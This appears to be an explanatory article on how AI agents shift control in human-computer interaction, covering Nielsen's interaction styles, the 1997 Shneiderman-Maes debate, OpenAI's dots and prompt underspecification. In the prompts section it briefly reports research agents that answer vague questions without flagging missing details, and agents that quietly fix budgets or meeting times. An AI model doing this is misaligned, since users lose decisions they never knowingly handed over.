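# How AI assistants change human-computer interaction: control, trust and human autonomy

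## How people have told computers what to do

Human-computer interaction is the study of how people use computers and how to design computers they can use well. For most of its history, the field typically studied a person who decided on each step and a machine that carried it out. Since the early 2020s, many people have begun to describe the result they want in ordinary language and let an AI assistant work out how to reach it. An AI assistant is an AI system that helps a person through conversation, action or both. An AI agent is an assistant with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or buying things. Giving such a system a job is delegation, which *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines as the transfer of authority to execute a task, so that the system acts on the user's behalf.

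Using a computer involves setting a goal, choosing the steps and judging the result. The machine can take over some of these jobs without taking over the others. People often say that this change passes control from the user to the machine, but how far that is true depends on which jobs count as control.

### Batches, commands and outcomes

The best-known classification, by the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen (2023) in *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years*, divides the history of computing into three styles of interaction. The first, batch processing, began in about 1945. Users wrote out the complete workflow in advance, often as a deck of punched cards, handed it to a data centre and came back later for a printout, often the next morning. A slight error could mean meaningless output or none at all, and getting a job right commonly took several days.

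In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) imagined using a computer to direct a battle when getting an answer took days. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it, then produces a sheet of paper twenty feet long that only suggests a tactic to simulate. Licklider hoped instead for a close partnership in which people would set the goals and judge the results while machines did the routine work in between. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) set out a programme for raising people's ability to understand and solve complex problems. The paper describes an architect at a screen with a computer "clerk" that redraws the building on request and works out when a window will reflect glare onto the road.

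Both hopes needed a machine that responded while the person was still thinking about the problem. Time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once, made that practical around 1964, the date Nielsen gives for the second style, command-based interaction. The user and the computer take turns, one command at a time. The user can see the result of each command before choosing the next, and so can start without a fully worked-out goal. The style has lasted through typed command lines, full-screen text terminals and the graphical interfaces that have dominated since the Macintosh of 1984. Nielsen groups them together because the user still picks every step.

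Command-based interfaces vary widely in how much they show the user. A Unix command that worked typically printed nothing, so the user had to check separately what had changed. Good graphical interfaces show the new state at once. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman coined the term direct manipulation for the most visible kind of command-based interaction, and *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) repeats his three criteria. The object of interest stays in view. The user acts on it physically or presses labelled buttons, without having to learn complex syntax. Operations are quick, small and reversible, and their effect is visible immediately.

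In Nielsen's third style, intent-based interaction, the user states the desired outcome and leaves the method to the system. His example was a request for a magazine cover showing a cowboy in a space suit on an airless planet. An image generator returned four candidates in seconds, whereas an illustrator using Photoshop in 2021 would have issued hundreds of commands. Nielsen wrote that this "completely reverses the locus of control" compared with command-based interaction. He doubted that the word "interaction" still applied, since there was no turn-taking.

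The same essay supplies reasons to soften the claim. Nielsen disliked the space suits in his pictures and wanted another round with the system to fix them, which is turn-taking again. He also pointed out that people who don't know how a thing was made can find it harder to correct, and he expected future systems to mix requests with clicking. The phrase about reversal fits a single request better than it fits an afternoon's work with an assistant. (How far direct manipulation should give way to delegation is an older dispute, which goes back to the 1990s.)

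### One meeting, moved four ways

Suppose Ana has to move Thursday's project meeting to a time next week when she and two colleagues are all free.

With batch processing, she writes the whole procedure for moving the meeting, including what should happen if no time suits everyone. She submits it and reads the printout the next morning. At a command line, she types a command to list next week's appointments, reads the list and chooses Tuesday at ten. She then types a second command to move the meeting and a third to notify the others. In a graphical calendar, she views the three schedules side by side and drags the meeting from Thursday to Tuesday. If it lands in the wrong place, she drags it back.

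With an AI agent, a user can type "Move Thursday's project meeting to next week, when everyone is free." The agent reads the calendars, finds that everyone is free on Tuesday at ten and Wednesday at four, chooses Tuesday, changes the entry and writes to the user's colleagues.

| Style | Who chooses the steps | Who checks the result |
|---|---|---|
| Batch processing | Ana, all of them in advance | Ana, once the whole job has run |
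| Command line | Ana, one at a time | Ana, after each command, often by asking for the new state |
| Graphical interface | Ana, one at a time | Ana, continuously, by looking |
| AI agent | The agent | Ana, usually at the end, if she checks at all |

The choice of steps has moved from Ana to the agent. Ana still set most of the goal, but the agent decided a small part of it when it picked a time, because her sentence did not say whether she would rather meet on Tuesday morning or Wednesday afternoon. She may have had a preference, so the choice may have been more than a detail of method. Checking is still her job, but she is now checking work she did not do, and she cannot take back the message because her colleagues have already read it.

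The timing of this style is closer to that of batch processing, the oldest style, than to that of the style it replaces. Agents that run for hours bring back the waiting of the batch era, as Nielsen observed in a later essay, *Intent by Discovery*. But the two differ greatly, because batch users had written every instruction and knew what should have happened. *Intent by Discovery* still describes the change as a reversal, but its description of the user moving from operator to supervisor is more exact. Supervisors have a kind of control, provided they can tell what the agent has done.

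### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, cognitive scientists then at the University of California, San Diego, gave the field its standard account of why a machine can be hard to use, which describes two gaps that a user must cross. The gulf of execution lies between what a person wants and the actions the system accepts. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the system displays and what the person needs to know to judge whether they have met their goal. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people face both gulfs with door handles as well as with advanced technology.

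Hutchins and colleagues illustrate the second gulf with a water tank. An operator wants to control how fast the water rises, but the gauge shows only the current level. To learn the rate, the operator has to watch the gauge, remember earlier readings and compare them mentally. The readings contain the necessary information, but not in terms that match the operator's goal. A gauge that displayed the rate would remove that work.

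On the execution side, practice can seem to narrow the gap. Hutchins and colleagues quote an expert in the text editor vi who thinks "delete that word" and finds that his fingers have already typed the two letters that do it. This feels completely direct to him, but they argue that the distance between intention and command is as large as ever and that he has become quick at crossing it. Designers can shorten the distance itself by offering a language closer to the task, so that the machine does the translating. In 1985, though, the better a language fitted one kind of task, the worse it served for everything else.

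AI assistants weaken that trade-off, because people can describe almost any task in ordinary language and the model translates the description into operations. People still have to put what they want into words, which is hard enough that researchers have named a third gulf for it, the "gulf of envisioning".

In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) tested how much an AI assistant narrows the gulf of execution in practice. They had 73 undergraduates do sixteen small tasks in a web application for managing posts and user accounts. One group had only the graphical interface. A second could also use an AI assistant, and a third had the same choice but was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. Students with only the graphical interface averaged 9.99 clicks per task, compared with 5.71 in the group told to rely on the assistant. These two groups took about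 the same time, 48.2 and 46.6 seconds respectively, a difference that chance could easily produce. The times included wording the request, waiting for the reply and checking the outcome, so these steps may have taken up the time saved on clicking, though the researchers did not time them separately.

The experiment probably understates what delegation can save. Many students in the third group hardly used the assistant despite their instructions, and Dizon and colleagues attribute the drop in clicks to a few handoffs that each replaced a sequence of finding, navigating and acting. The tasks were also short, and a job that takes under a minute by hand leaves little room for improvement.

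The new style can widen the gulf of evaluation. People who perform each step themselves know what has changed without extra effort. When they delegate the steps, they lose that knowledge, and the system has to provide a substitute. Nielsen writes that "execution is cheap, but evaluation becomes the bottleneck". *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance* (2026) gives an example in which a designer asks for a "professional dashboard" and receives one with a dark theme. The theme may reflect the model's interpretation of "professional", a common pattern for dashboards, or an arbitrary choice. The designer cannot tell which from the screen, so evaluation turns into "detective work".

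Longer jobs should widen the gap further, because later steps hide early assumptions. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) make this argument about spreadsheets, where the grid shows values and hides the formulas behind them, in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*. They built an agent that pauses at each significant change, shows the formula and the reason for it, and accepts corrections on the spot. Sixteen people did one financial task with this agent and another with a version that applied all its changes and then summarised them. Participants succeeded at a similar share of subtasks with the two versions (53% and 50% respectively), but they understood the step-by-step agent's work better. When asked to explain what the agent had done and why, they made an average of 4.38 relevant points after using the step-by-step version and 2.94 after using the other.

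This is decent evidence, from a small sample, that people understand a sequence of steps better than a finished product. It does not settle whether AI has widened the gulf, because both versions used an agent and nobody did the task by hand for comparison. For now, the claim that it has is based more on reasoning about how AI could widen the gulf than on measurements.

The gulf does not have to widen, either. In the application Dizon and colleagues built, the screen jumped to the relevant page after the assistant acted, so that students could see the change. An assistant could also help with the water tank by using the gauge readings to calculate how fast the water is rising and stating the rate in the operator's own terms. The operator would then need some reason to believe the figure.

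### Usability, trust and two meanings of autonomy

People usually judge an interface by its usability. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), the international standard from ISO, defines usability as the extent to which particular users can achieve particular goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a particular context. Usability is an outcome of use, not a fixed property of the product. The same scheduling agent might be highly usable for Ana but much less so for a secretary who is responsible for someone else's calendar and has to verify every change. The standard's definition of efficiency includes human effort as well as time, so the students who clicked less gained some efficiency even though they finished no sooner.

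Trust is different from reliance. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to harm. Reliance is behaviour, using what the system offers. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because switching it on takes longer than doing the job by hand. In the students' logs, use of the assistant varied far more from person to person than from task to task, and riskier operations such as deletion did not put people off. Dizon and colleagues suspect that a general disposition to trust machines explains this pattern, but they could not tell because they recorded only behaviour, not trust.

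People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. They also cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. The crew's error, accepting a system's output or action when it is wrong, is called overreliance.

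"Autonomy" is more confusing, because engineers and philosophers use it to mean different things. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses it to mean how far an agent is designed to operate "without user involvement". The European Union's AI Act, quoted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), similarly refers to "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". "Independence" is the plainer word for this property of a system.

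The word "autonomy" has an older and more demanding meaning when applied to people. It comes from the Greek for self-rule, and *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* traces it back to cities and states that governed themselves. Today, according to *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026), a person's autonomy usually means the ability to make informed decisions free of coercion. An autonomous person can therefore form judgments and act on values that are their own. The typical "autonomous" machine is not autonomous in this sense, because someone else sets its goals and rules. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that philosophers object to the engineering usage because it blurs autonomy with automatic operation, though the paper grants that the boundary is fluid in software.

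Using separate words for a machine's independence and a person's autonomy also helps in practice, because a single word can suggest that whatever the machine gains, the person must lose. If Ana lets an agent manage her calendar and spends the time she saves on work she cares about, the system has become more independent without harming her autonomy. A chatbot that does nothing until someone types has very little independence, yet months of conversation with it could leave a person with beliefs and values that are not really his own.

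## Direct control or delegation: the 1997 debate and today's forecasts

In 1997 two computer scientists debated whether people should keep operating software themselves or start delegating to it. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, defended direct manipulation, the style of interface he had named in 1982. Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, argued for software agents, programs that use information about a user's preferences to act on the user's behalf. They debated at one conference in January and another in March, and excerpts appear in Shneiderman and Maes's *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997).

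Shneiderman and Maes both made predictions. Consumer agents that largely fit Maes's description reached the public in September 2026, and there are some early figures on how much people use them.

### What Shneiderman and Maes argued

Shneiderman told the audience that responsibility would be his central issue. He wanted people to understand what is on the screen, predict what the system will do and feel in control, because they are then willing to take responsibility for their decisions. A press release from CHI 97 (1997), the March conference, gave a second argument for his side, that most people want "control and a sense of accomplishment".

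His demonstrations showed how much he thought people could do with visible controls. FilmFinder plotted 1,500 films as coloured points, arranged by year and popularity. The user dragged sliders to remove films that were too long or of the wrong kind, and the display updated within a tenth of a second. Once fewer than 25 films remained, their titles appeared. Another display plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how many days they had waited for a decision about treatment. Some of the points formed odd lines that looked like a bug, but clicking on them showed that these teenagers had all come in on the same day, in the same county, for possessing narcotics, because of a series of police drug busts.

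Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern people quickly see. That argument is weaker now because an AI agent can write and run its own analysis, so a programmer doesn't have to foresee the pattern. His point about responsibility doesn't depend on what agents can find.

Maes argued that the conditions that had suited direct manipulation were disappearing. Twenty years earlier, a computer held only what its user had put there. By 1997 it gave access to a network that changed constantly and that nobody had organised. The typical user had changed from a trained professional to a consumer who could not program a video recorder. People also had more and more tasks to keep track of, and she thought anyone with too much to do eventually has to delegate, as professors do to students and assistants.

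Her strongest argument is that people may not want to do a task themselves, however good the controls are. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she still wouldn't repair it, because she did not want to bother with fixing cars. She accepted that she would never learn about cars and would give up control over the details of the repair, as long as the job was done reasonably well and saved her time.

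For example, a user of Kasbah, one of her group's systems, could tell an agent to sell a U2 album, ask $12 at first, go no lower than $9 and hold out on price until nearly the end of two months. The agent then negotiated with other people or their agents, while the user kept control of the terms.

### The rebuttals

Shneiderman opened his rebuttal by welcoming Maes as a convert. He quoted an earlier text of hers in which agents "will appear as living entities on the screen". He contrasted it with her closing slide about users' understanding and control, which he said he could have written himself. Maes replied that the quotation came from her group's work on animated characters, which was separate from its work on software agents.

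They then disagreed about Firefly, a service from Maes's company that recommended entertainment. Shneiderman had searched its website for agents and found none, only a note that the company used to be called Agents, Inc. He saw a pleasant direct-manipulation interface. Maes answered that the agent was there, following users' preferences and making suggestions, and that the most successful agents so far were practically invisible.

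This exchange brought Shneiderman and Maes closer than the debate's title suggests. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on adaptive software. He had no objection to clever algorithms "below the table", as in a car whose engine adjusts itself while the driver turns the key and steps on the gas, as long as users could still predict what would happen. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation rather than replace it, and that users must be able to bypass them. She imagined a version of FilmFinder in which an agent highlights the parts of the display that the user might like. In her view, they disagreed partly because he worked with professionals and well-organised data, while she worked with occasional users and the Web.

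Maes and Shneiderman's remaining disagreements came up in the audience's questions. One person asked how their ideas applied to cockpits and medical systems, where mistakes are dangerous. Maes said she had chosen tasks in which an error does little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page, because she expected that agents that are always right would be very hard to build. Shneiderman replied that operators who cannot predict an automatic system tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it could help. Another person asked Shneiderman how much unexpected behaviour he would allow before a program counted as an agent. He admitted that he was "sort of not answering" the question, saying that he favoured automation that preserves people's control and responsibility.

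Shneiderman and Maes never settled the question of responsibility. Shneiderman feared that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents lets programmers and operators escape blame for failures. Maes agreed that people should be responsible for their agents but thought the issue was no different for agents than for other software.

A sidebar to the transcript shows why it is hard to assign responsibility for an automated decision. During the March debate, Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague was taking pictures with it at the time, and almost all of them came out blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman put part of the blame on himself for giving poor instructions, part on the photographer, and perhaps part on the manufacturer for a design that gave no proper feedback.

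### OpenAI's dots and Maes's four marks of an agent

Maes wrote that a software agent differs from ordinary software in being personalized, proactive, long-lived and adaptive. OpenAI's dots, launched on 29 September 2026, are a good test of how closely current products match her list. A dot is an always-on AI agent inside ChatGPT. Riley reported in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (2026) that it has its own computer in the cloud and can use more than 4,000 apps. Meta had released a similar agent, Muse, in the United States three weeks before dots launched. Two other rivals, Instinct and Fo, were already running, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI向全球ChatGPT Plus用户推送智能体Dots，支持自动盯降价与授权付款* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

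| Maes's mark | What she meant | How dots compare |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | The agent knows the user's habits, preferences and interests | A dot learns its owner's preferences from feedback |
| Proactive | The agent can take the initiative | A dot with no assigned task looks for ways to help |
| Long-lived | The agent keeps running while the user does other things | A dot works in the cloud and takes on continuing jobs |
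| Adaptive | The agent follows the user's interests as they change | Feedback gives a dot the means, but only long use would show how well it does this |

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* comes close to Maes's wording when it promises that dots "find ways to help before you ask". In one example, a dot finds that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. In another, it watches several websites for apartments that suit the owner's budget. The apartment search shows why the last row of the table is uncertain, because an agent can learn that someone wants an apartment but may not detect, months later, that they have stopped looking.

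Dots also have some of the features Shneiderman asked for. In his closing remarks, he urged supporters of agents to show people what is happening so that they can monitor and supervise the work. A dot's owner can inspect its cloud computer. An activity view lists what the dot is doing, what it has finished and what it is still watching, and lets the owner delete unwanted tasks. When a dot looks for work on its own initiative, it can read its owner's connected apps but cannot send messages or change anything.

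The product departs in one respect from what both debaters recommended. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes dots as colourful, fuzzy characters that users can name. Maes said a successful agent did not need a cute character, and Shneiderman thought such characters misled designers and deceived users.

Dots also go beyond the low-stakes tasks Maes chose to work on, because they can spend money. For each purchase, the user checks the item, the total and the card, then confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. This caution is understandable, since the most advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed over a third of the time on ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks drawn from more than ten million anonymised real interactions, according to 凤凰网科技.

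### Four forecasts about the next interface

Maes and Shneiderman ended up agreeing that agents and visible controls would have to coexist. Current forecasts differ mainly over whether people will encounter agents or visible controls first.

Nielsen expects software to settle into three layers. In the first, the user states an outcome by typing, speaking or showing the system something. In the second, the agent presents its plan and data sources, and asks for consent before any important action. Afterwards, it gives the user a receipt listing what it changed, what it assumed and what can still be undone. The third layer is the graphical user interface (GUI). Nielsen writes that the "GUI will not disappear; it will be demoted", and he expects people to keep it for detailed corrections and emergencies.

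This arrangement would have helped Ana, whose agent picked a new meeting time without asking her. She would have seen the proposed time before her colleagues did, and could have dragged the meeting to the other free slot. Nielsen points out that this is still direct manipulation, but the user now moves the parts of a plan. He bases the forecast on reasoning about how people supervise automated systems, and reports no trial of the three layers together. Reading every plan also takes time, and for a small job it could take as long as doing the work.

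A second forecast is that AI will build the interface to suit the task. *DuetUI* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype in which an agent breaks a large goal, such as planning a trip, into subtasks and generates an interface for them. The user's actions in that interface then guide what the agent generates next. For example, if someone removes a museum from an itinerary, the system can treat this as a sign of what they want, so they don't have to put the correction into words.

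The idea came from an earlier study in which twelve people, aged 20 to 27, designed their ideal interfaces for planning a trip and for moving to a new city. They could consult a chatbot, describe a screen for an AI tool to build, take notes or sketch. All twelve began with a rough aim and refined it after seeing a first result. Eleven had trouble working out what the AI could understand, and some avoided the sketching tool because they doubted it would interpret their drawings correctly. Participants also left out things that seemed obvious to them. One asked for a way to bookmark posts and assumed it would include a way to delete them.

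Xu and colleagues conclude that people want to shape such interfaces rather than just accept a finished one. Their study only partly supports this, because they asked participants to design interfaces, and people given that task will naturally try to shape them. The finding that goals develop along the way is better supported, since the instructions did not require it.

Xu and colleagues then had 24 people compare DuetUI with a baseline system. Based on activity logs and participants' own accounts, DuetUI significantly improved work efficiency and the interface's usability. This is encouraging for the method, but a comparison this small cannot show whether people would give up familiar apps for screens that an AI generates as they go.

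Shneiderman accepted adaptive software only if the part people see stays predictable. Generated interfaces change that part, which suggests a reason for doubt. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that generated interfaces have problems with stability and consistency, and they propose a lasting workspace that keeps the same structure throughout a task. If that works, it would remove much of this objection.

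The companies behind dots and Muse are betting on a third future, in which people seldom open an interface. The agent does most of its work in the background and contacts its owner when it has a question or a result. Owners still use conversation to keep in touch with it. They can message or call a dot in ChatGPT, or reach it through workplace services Slack and Teams. They can also text it from a phone, where it has the same memory, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

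The fourth view, presented in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026), is that conversation is a poor default for AI systems. Some of the reasons had already appeared in the 1997 debate. Shneiderman cited evidence that speaking a command takes up working memory that people need for solving problems, while pointing leaves that memory free. Maes largely agreed, adding that speech carries little information at a time and is often ambiguous. Typing avoids some of these difficulties with speech, but it does not solve the separate problem of choosing among many options. A chatbot can describe ten holiday homes, for example, but photographs shown side by side are easier to compare.

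Typed requests can still be a good option, even if they are a poor default. DoorDash, the American food-delivery company, already lets customers order by text message without opening its app. For someone who knows exactly what they want, typing a single sentence may be the quickest way to ask for it.

### How many people delegate everyday errands

In the autumn of 2026, three large consumer companies told investors how much business AI agents were bringing them. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) collects their statements.

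Uber's chief financial officer, Balaji Krishnamurthy, said on 4 November that agents had booked four rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries in the week of Halloween. Uber handled 320 million rides and deliveries that week, so agents accounted for about one in 635,000. On 29 October, DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, had reported "maybe several hundred orders in total" since the agents started running. Airbnb's Brian Chesky said on 5 November that "a very non-material number" of its nearly half a million daily bookings came through Muse and Instinct.

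A Chinese commentary, 爱范儿's *AI 打车，拿到“大结果”了吗？* (2026), explains that the Uber figure covers only completed trips that began with another company's assistant. Uber did not publish how many people tried and gave up, so the four rides don't show how often agents succeed. Some assistants also send customers back to the Uber app to finish. ChatGPT, for example, can help plan a ride, but the customer books and pays in the app. Uber did not break down which assistants or booking routes produced the four rides.

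The figures are also early. At Halloween, dots had been out for about a month, and only for subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan and some business plans. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that the feature needs a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company learn how people use it. OpenAI did not extend dots to its cheaper Plus plan until 2 December. All three companies that reported low numbers are also developing their own AI tools, which gives them a reason to play down the competition, although executives can't easily invent figures on an earnings call.

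Even with these allowances, four rides is a very small number, and Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, offered a convincing reason. The median customer needs 50 seconds to order a ride and 90 seconds to order from Uber Eats. These tasks are about as short as those in Dizon and colleagues' experiment, where delegating saved clicks but hardly any time. If delegation saves no time on such a short task, customers have little reason to try it, especially when the assistant might get the order wrong.

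Airbnb gives a different explanation. Chesky said that 80% of travellers like researching their trips, and that "discovering where to go and where to stay is part of the experience". Maes delegated her car repairs because she disliked the work, but many people apparently enjoy choosing a holiday. An agent that did it for them would take away something they value. Chesky has his own agent to promote, but Shneiderman's point about a sense of accomplishment also suggests that people will want to do some tasks themselves.

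People do delegate other chores. IT之家's *智能体叫车、点外卖“水土不服”，优步、DoorDash高管称没多少人用* (2026), a summary of reporting by Business Insider, describes consumers who let agents buy plane tickets and groceries or use them to track prices. Others hold back because they fear wrong orders or misuse of their credit cards. One early tester of dots had forgotten to bill a publication, and his agent noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval to send it. Voorhees (2026), who reviewed the product in *OpenAI’s Dots*, found himself using his dot "more and more" in the first days. These anecdotes come from people inclined to try new products, so they cannot show how common such delegation is.

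AI Founders' *AI agenti objednali za týden čtyři jízdy Uberem z 320 milionů* (2026), an article on a Czech business site, gives a much higher figure, citing an October study that found agents completed 1.52% of American online orders. Groceries led, and expensive goods lagged behind. The figure is second-hand and should be treated with caution, but the pattern agrees with the other reports. A weekly grocery order takes longer than hailing a car, and few people do it for pleasure.

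Rides may therefore be a poor test of delegation. Maes and OpenAI mostly chose examples that involve waiting and watching, such as selling an album over two months or keeping an eye on a bill. Each step is easy for a person, but they have to remember to keep doing it. An agent that runs all the time has an obvious advantage at these chores, but order counts from Uber and DoorDash can't measure it.

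### Which 1997 predictions held

Maes was right that agents would supplement graphical interfaces without replacing them. She also expected agents to rely more on machine learning than on the hand-built knowledge of traditional AI, and today's agents do, since they are built on language models. The ShellBench results show that her warning about errors still applies.

Her timing was poor. She expected the browser to become "the one and only interface" within a year, but people still hail cars from a dedicated app. She was right that nobody could take in the whole Web at a glance, but for most of the time since, people have relied on search engines and recommendations, which supply the "extra eyes" she asked for. Her "extra hands", agents that buy and sell for their owners, have taken nearly thirty years to reach ordinary consumers, and hardly anyone uses them yet for rides and restaurant meals.

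Shneiderman was most clearly wrong about natural language. He noted that companies had stopped selling their natural-language tools for databases and spreadsheets, and concluded that direct manipulation was "the surviving technology". This was a fair reading of the market in 1997, but the fault lay with those products rather than with the idea of using natural language to control software. He was also wrong that social interfaces had no future, since many people now hold conversations with software. His prediction that speech would remain useful only in certain niches is harder to judge. OpenAI lets people call their dots, but that does not show how many of them prefer talking to typing.

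His forecast was more accurate for recommendations based on other people's tastes, the method behind Firefly. He expected it to become important in many fields, and online shops and streaming services now depend on it. His picture of agents working below the table also describes some of the AI that people already use for shopping. Uber Eats customers can upload a photograph of a handwritten grocery list, and the app's AI fills their basket with the items. They delegate the searching and get an ordinary basket in an app they already know. Khosrowshahi told investors that these baskets are about twice the average size, though this may only mean that the feature attracts people with long lists.

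## Saying what you want: prompts and their limits

People usually put only part of their goal into a prompt, the written instructions they give an AI model. The assistant guesses the rest and picks steps that fit its guess. The result can look finished even if the guess is wrong. An Uber Eats customer who uploads a photograph of a grocery list leaves much less to guess, because they have already decided what to buy.

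### What "plan my Chicago trip" leaves open

Nielsen argues that a usable request has at least three parts: the desired outcome, the constraints on how the system may reach it, and a limit on what the system may do by itself. His example of an inadequate request, "Plan my Chicago trip", includes only the outcome. The assistant would also need to know the budget, which meetings cannot move, and whether it may buy tickets or only prepare options.

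Suppose Ana types those four words to an agent that can read her calendar and use her credit card. Now suppose she writes instead, "Plan my Chicago trip for under $900. My meetings at nine on Tuesday and two on Wednesday can't move. Show me two options and don't buy anything."

| Decision | Who makes it after the short request | Who makes it after the longer one |
|---|---|---|
| How much to spend | The agent, perhaps by assuming a typical price | Ana |
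| Which meetings to plan around | The agent, from a calendar that may not show which ones can move | Ana |
| When to travel | The agent | The agent, within the times Ana's meetings allow |
| Which flight and hotel | The agent | Ana, from the two options the agent picked |
| Whether to buy | The agent, or a default its maker chose | Ana |

In the first case, the agent set Ana's budget because a plan needs a price range and she hadn't given one. Control can move from a user to an agent this way without anyone deciding that it should.

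With the longer request, Ana keeps the decisions she probably cares about most, though the agent still chooses which two hotels she sees. No request can cover everything, so she most needs to state the details the agent would otherwise guess wrong, and she has to work out which details those are.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what people leave out of their questions. They collected two weeks of questions that three junior researchers put to a research agent, an assistant that searches for documents and writes a report with citations. They compared 203 first questions with the versions the researchers arrived at after seeing an answer. In 176 cases, the final version added information. This was most often the scope, such as a period or population (45% of those cases), followed by precise technical terms (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%).

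Wen and colleagues next removed these kinds of details from benchmark questions and gave both versions to three research agents. Most often, the agents answered the vaguer question without indicating that they had noticed anything missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued without asking. Answers to the vaguer questions met the original need less well, but their citations were about as accurate as those in answers to the full questions. Someone could therefore check every reference in a report and not notice that it answers a different question.

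Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured who makes the decisions when people work with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Users therefore kept most of the control over the goal. But Claude made nearly a third of the planning decisions, and the figures don't separate the ones people handed over on purpose from the ones they never noticed.

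### The articulation barrier

Some people know what they want but have trouble writing it down. Nielsen (2023) argued in *The Articulation Barrier* that chat-based AI requires users to write clear prose, and that half the population of rich countries cannot write well enough to use ChatGPT well. His best guess was that only about 10% of people in these countries could make advanced use of it.

He based this on international reading tests from 2012 to 2017, which sort adults into levels up to Level 5. He says readers below Level 3 cannot piece together meaning across longer stretches of text. The OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults* gives newer results. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 27% of adults aged 25 to 64 scored at Level 1 or below in 2023, 31% at Level 2, and 42% at Level 3 or above.

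Nielsen's "half" therefore holds only if Level 2 counts as low literacy. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills and why does it matter?* counts only Level 1 and below. By that standard, 27% of adults in the United States had low literacy in 2023, according to the University of Hamburg's *Adults with low literacy skills in the United States* (2025), as did 20% in Germany, according to its companion, *Adults with low literacy skills in Germany* (2025).

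These are also reading tests. Nielsen acknowledged that he had found no large international studies of writing, but he reasoned that the problem was probably worse than reading scores suggest, because writing is harder than reading. Even if he is right, weak writers may still get good answers, depending on how well the model handles their prompts.

Current models seem to handle clumsy wording quite well. In *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) had an AI rewrite medical exam questions in several styles. GPT-5.4-mini answered 82.4% correctly when the questions were in the plain, slightly vague style of someone with limited literacy, and 83.4% when the original questions came with expert instructions on how to reason. This was the only statistically significant difference in ten comparisons between styles.

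In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) found a somewhat larger effect on writing tasks. They gave 34 open models English prompts that imitated different levels of fluency, and scored the prompts on a four-point scale for qualities such as organisation and vocabulary. Each one-point increase in one of these qualities was associated with an answer that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. For comparison, making a model ten times larger added about 0.21 points. The models did not copy spelling mistakes, but a poorly organised request tended to produce a poorly organised text. This puts people who turn to AI because they find writing in English hard at a disadvantage.

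Both experiments tried to preserve the meaning of each request, but real people leave things out. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Some used one of three AI models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

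Some accuracy was lost during the conversations, when the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the person's first message left out necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later. Even more accuracy was lost afterwards, when people left the right suggestion out of their final answer, which better prompts alone would not fix.

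The models in this study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now several generations old, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing symptoms. Even so, the results suggest that missing facts can be a much bigger problem for users than the awkward prose Nielsen worried about.

The best-tested remedy addresses wording, which is the smaller problem. Jin and colleagues built a program that rewrites a prompt before it reaches the model, for instance by changing "3 HIV medicines" to "three-drug antiretroviral regimen". The program raised accuracy on the low-literacy questions to 83.4%, and accuracy no longer differed significantly between styles. But it can't supply a symptom the patient never mentioned, and it might change the meaning of an ambiguous request.

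Nielsen favours galleries of example styles, because people find it easier to pick a picture they like than to describe it. *OOPrompt* (2026) gives this a little support. It describes a prototype that splits a request into separate properties for the user to edit. Most participants saw almost no benefit in its suggestions for rewording a property, and some said they needed examples instead. They had not been given such examples, though, so their comments don't show that a gallery would have improved the results.

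### The gulf of envisioning

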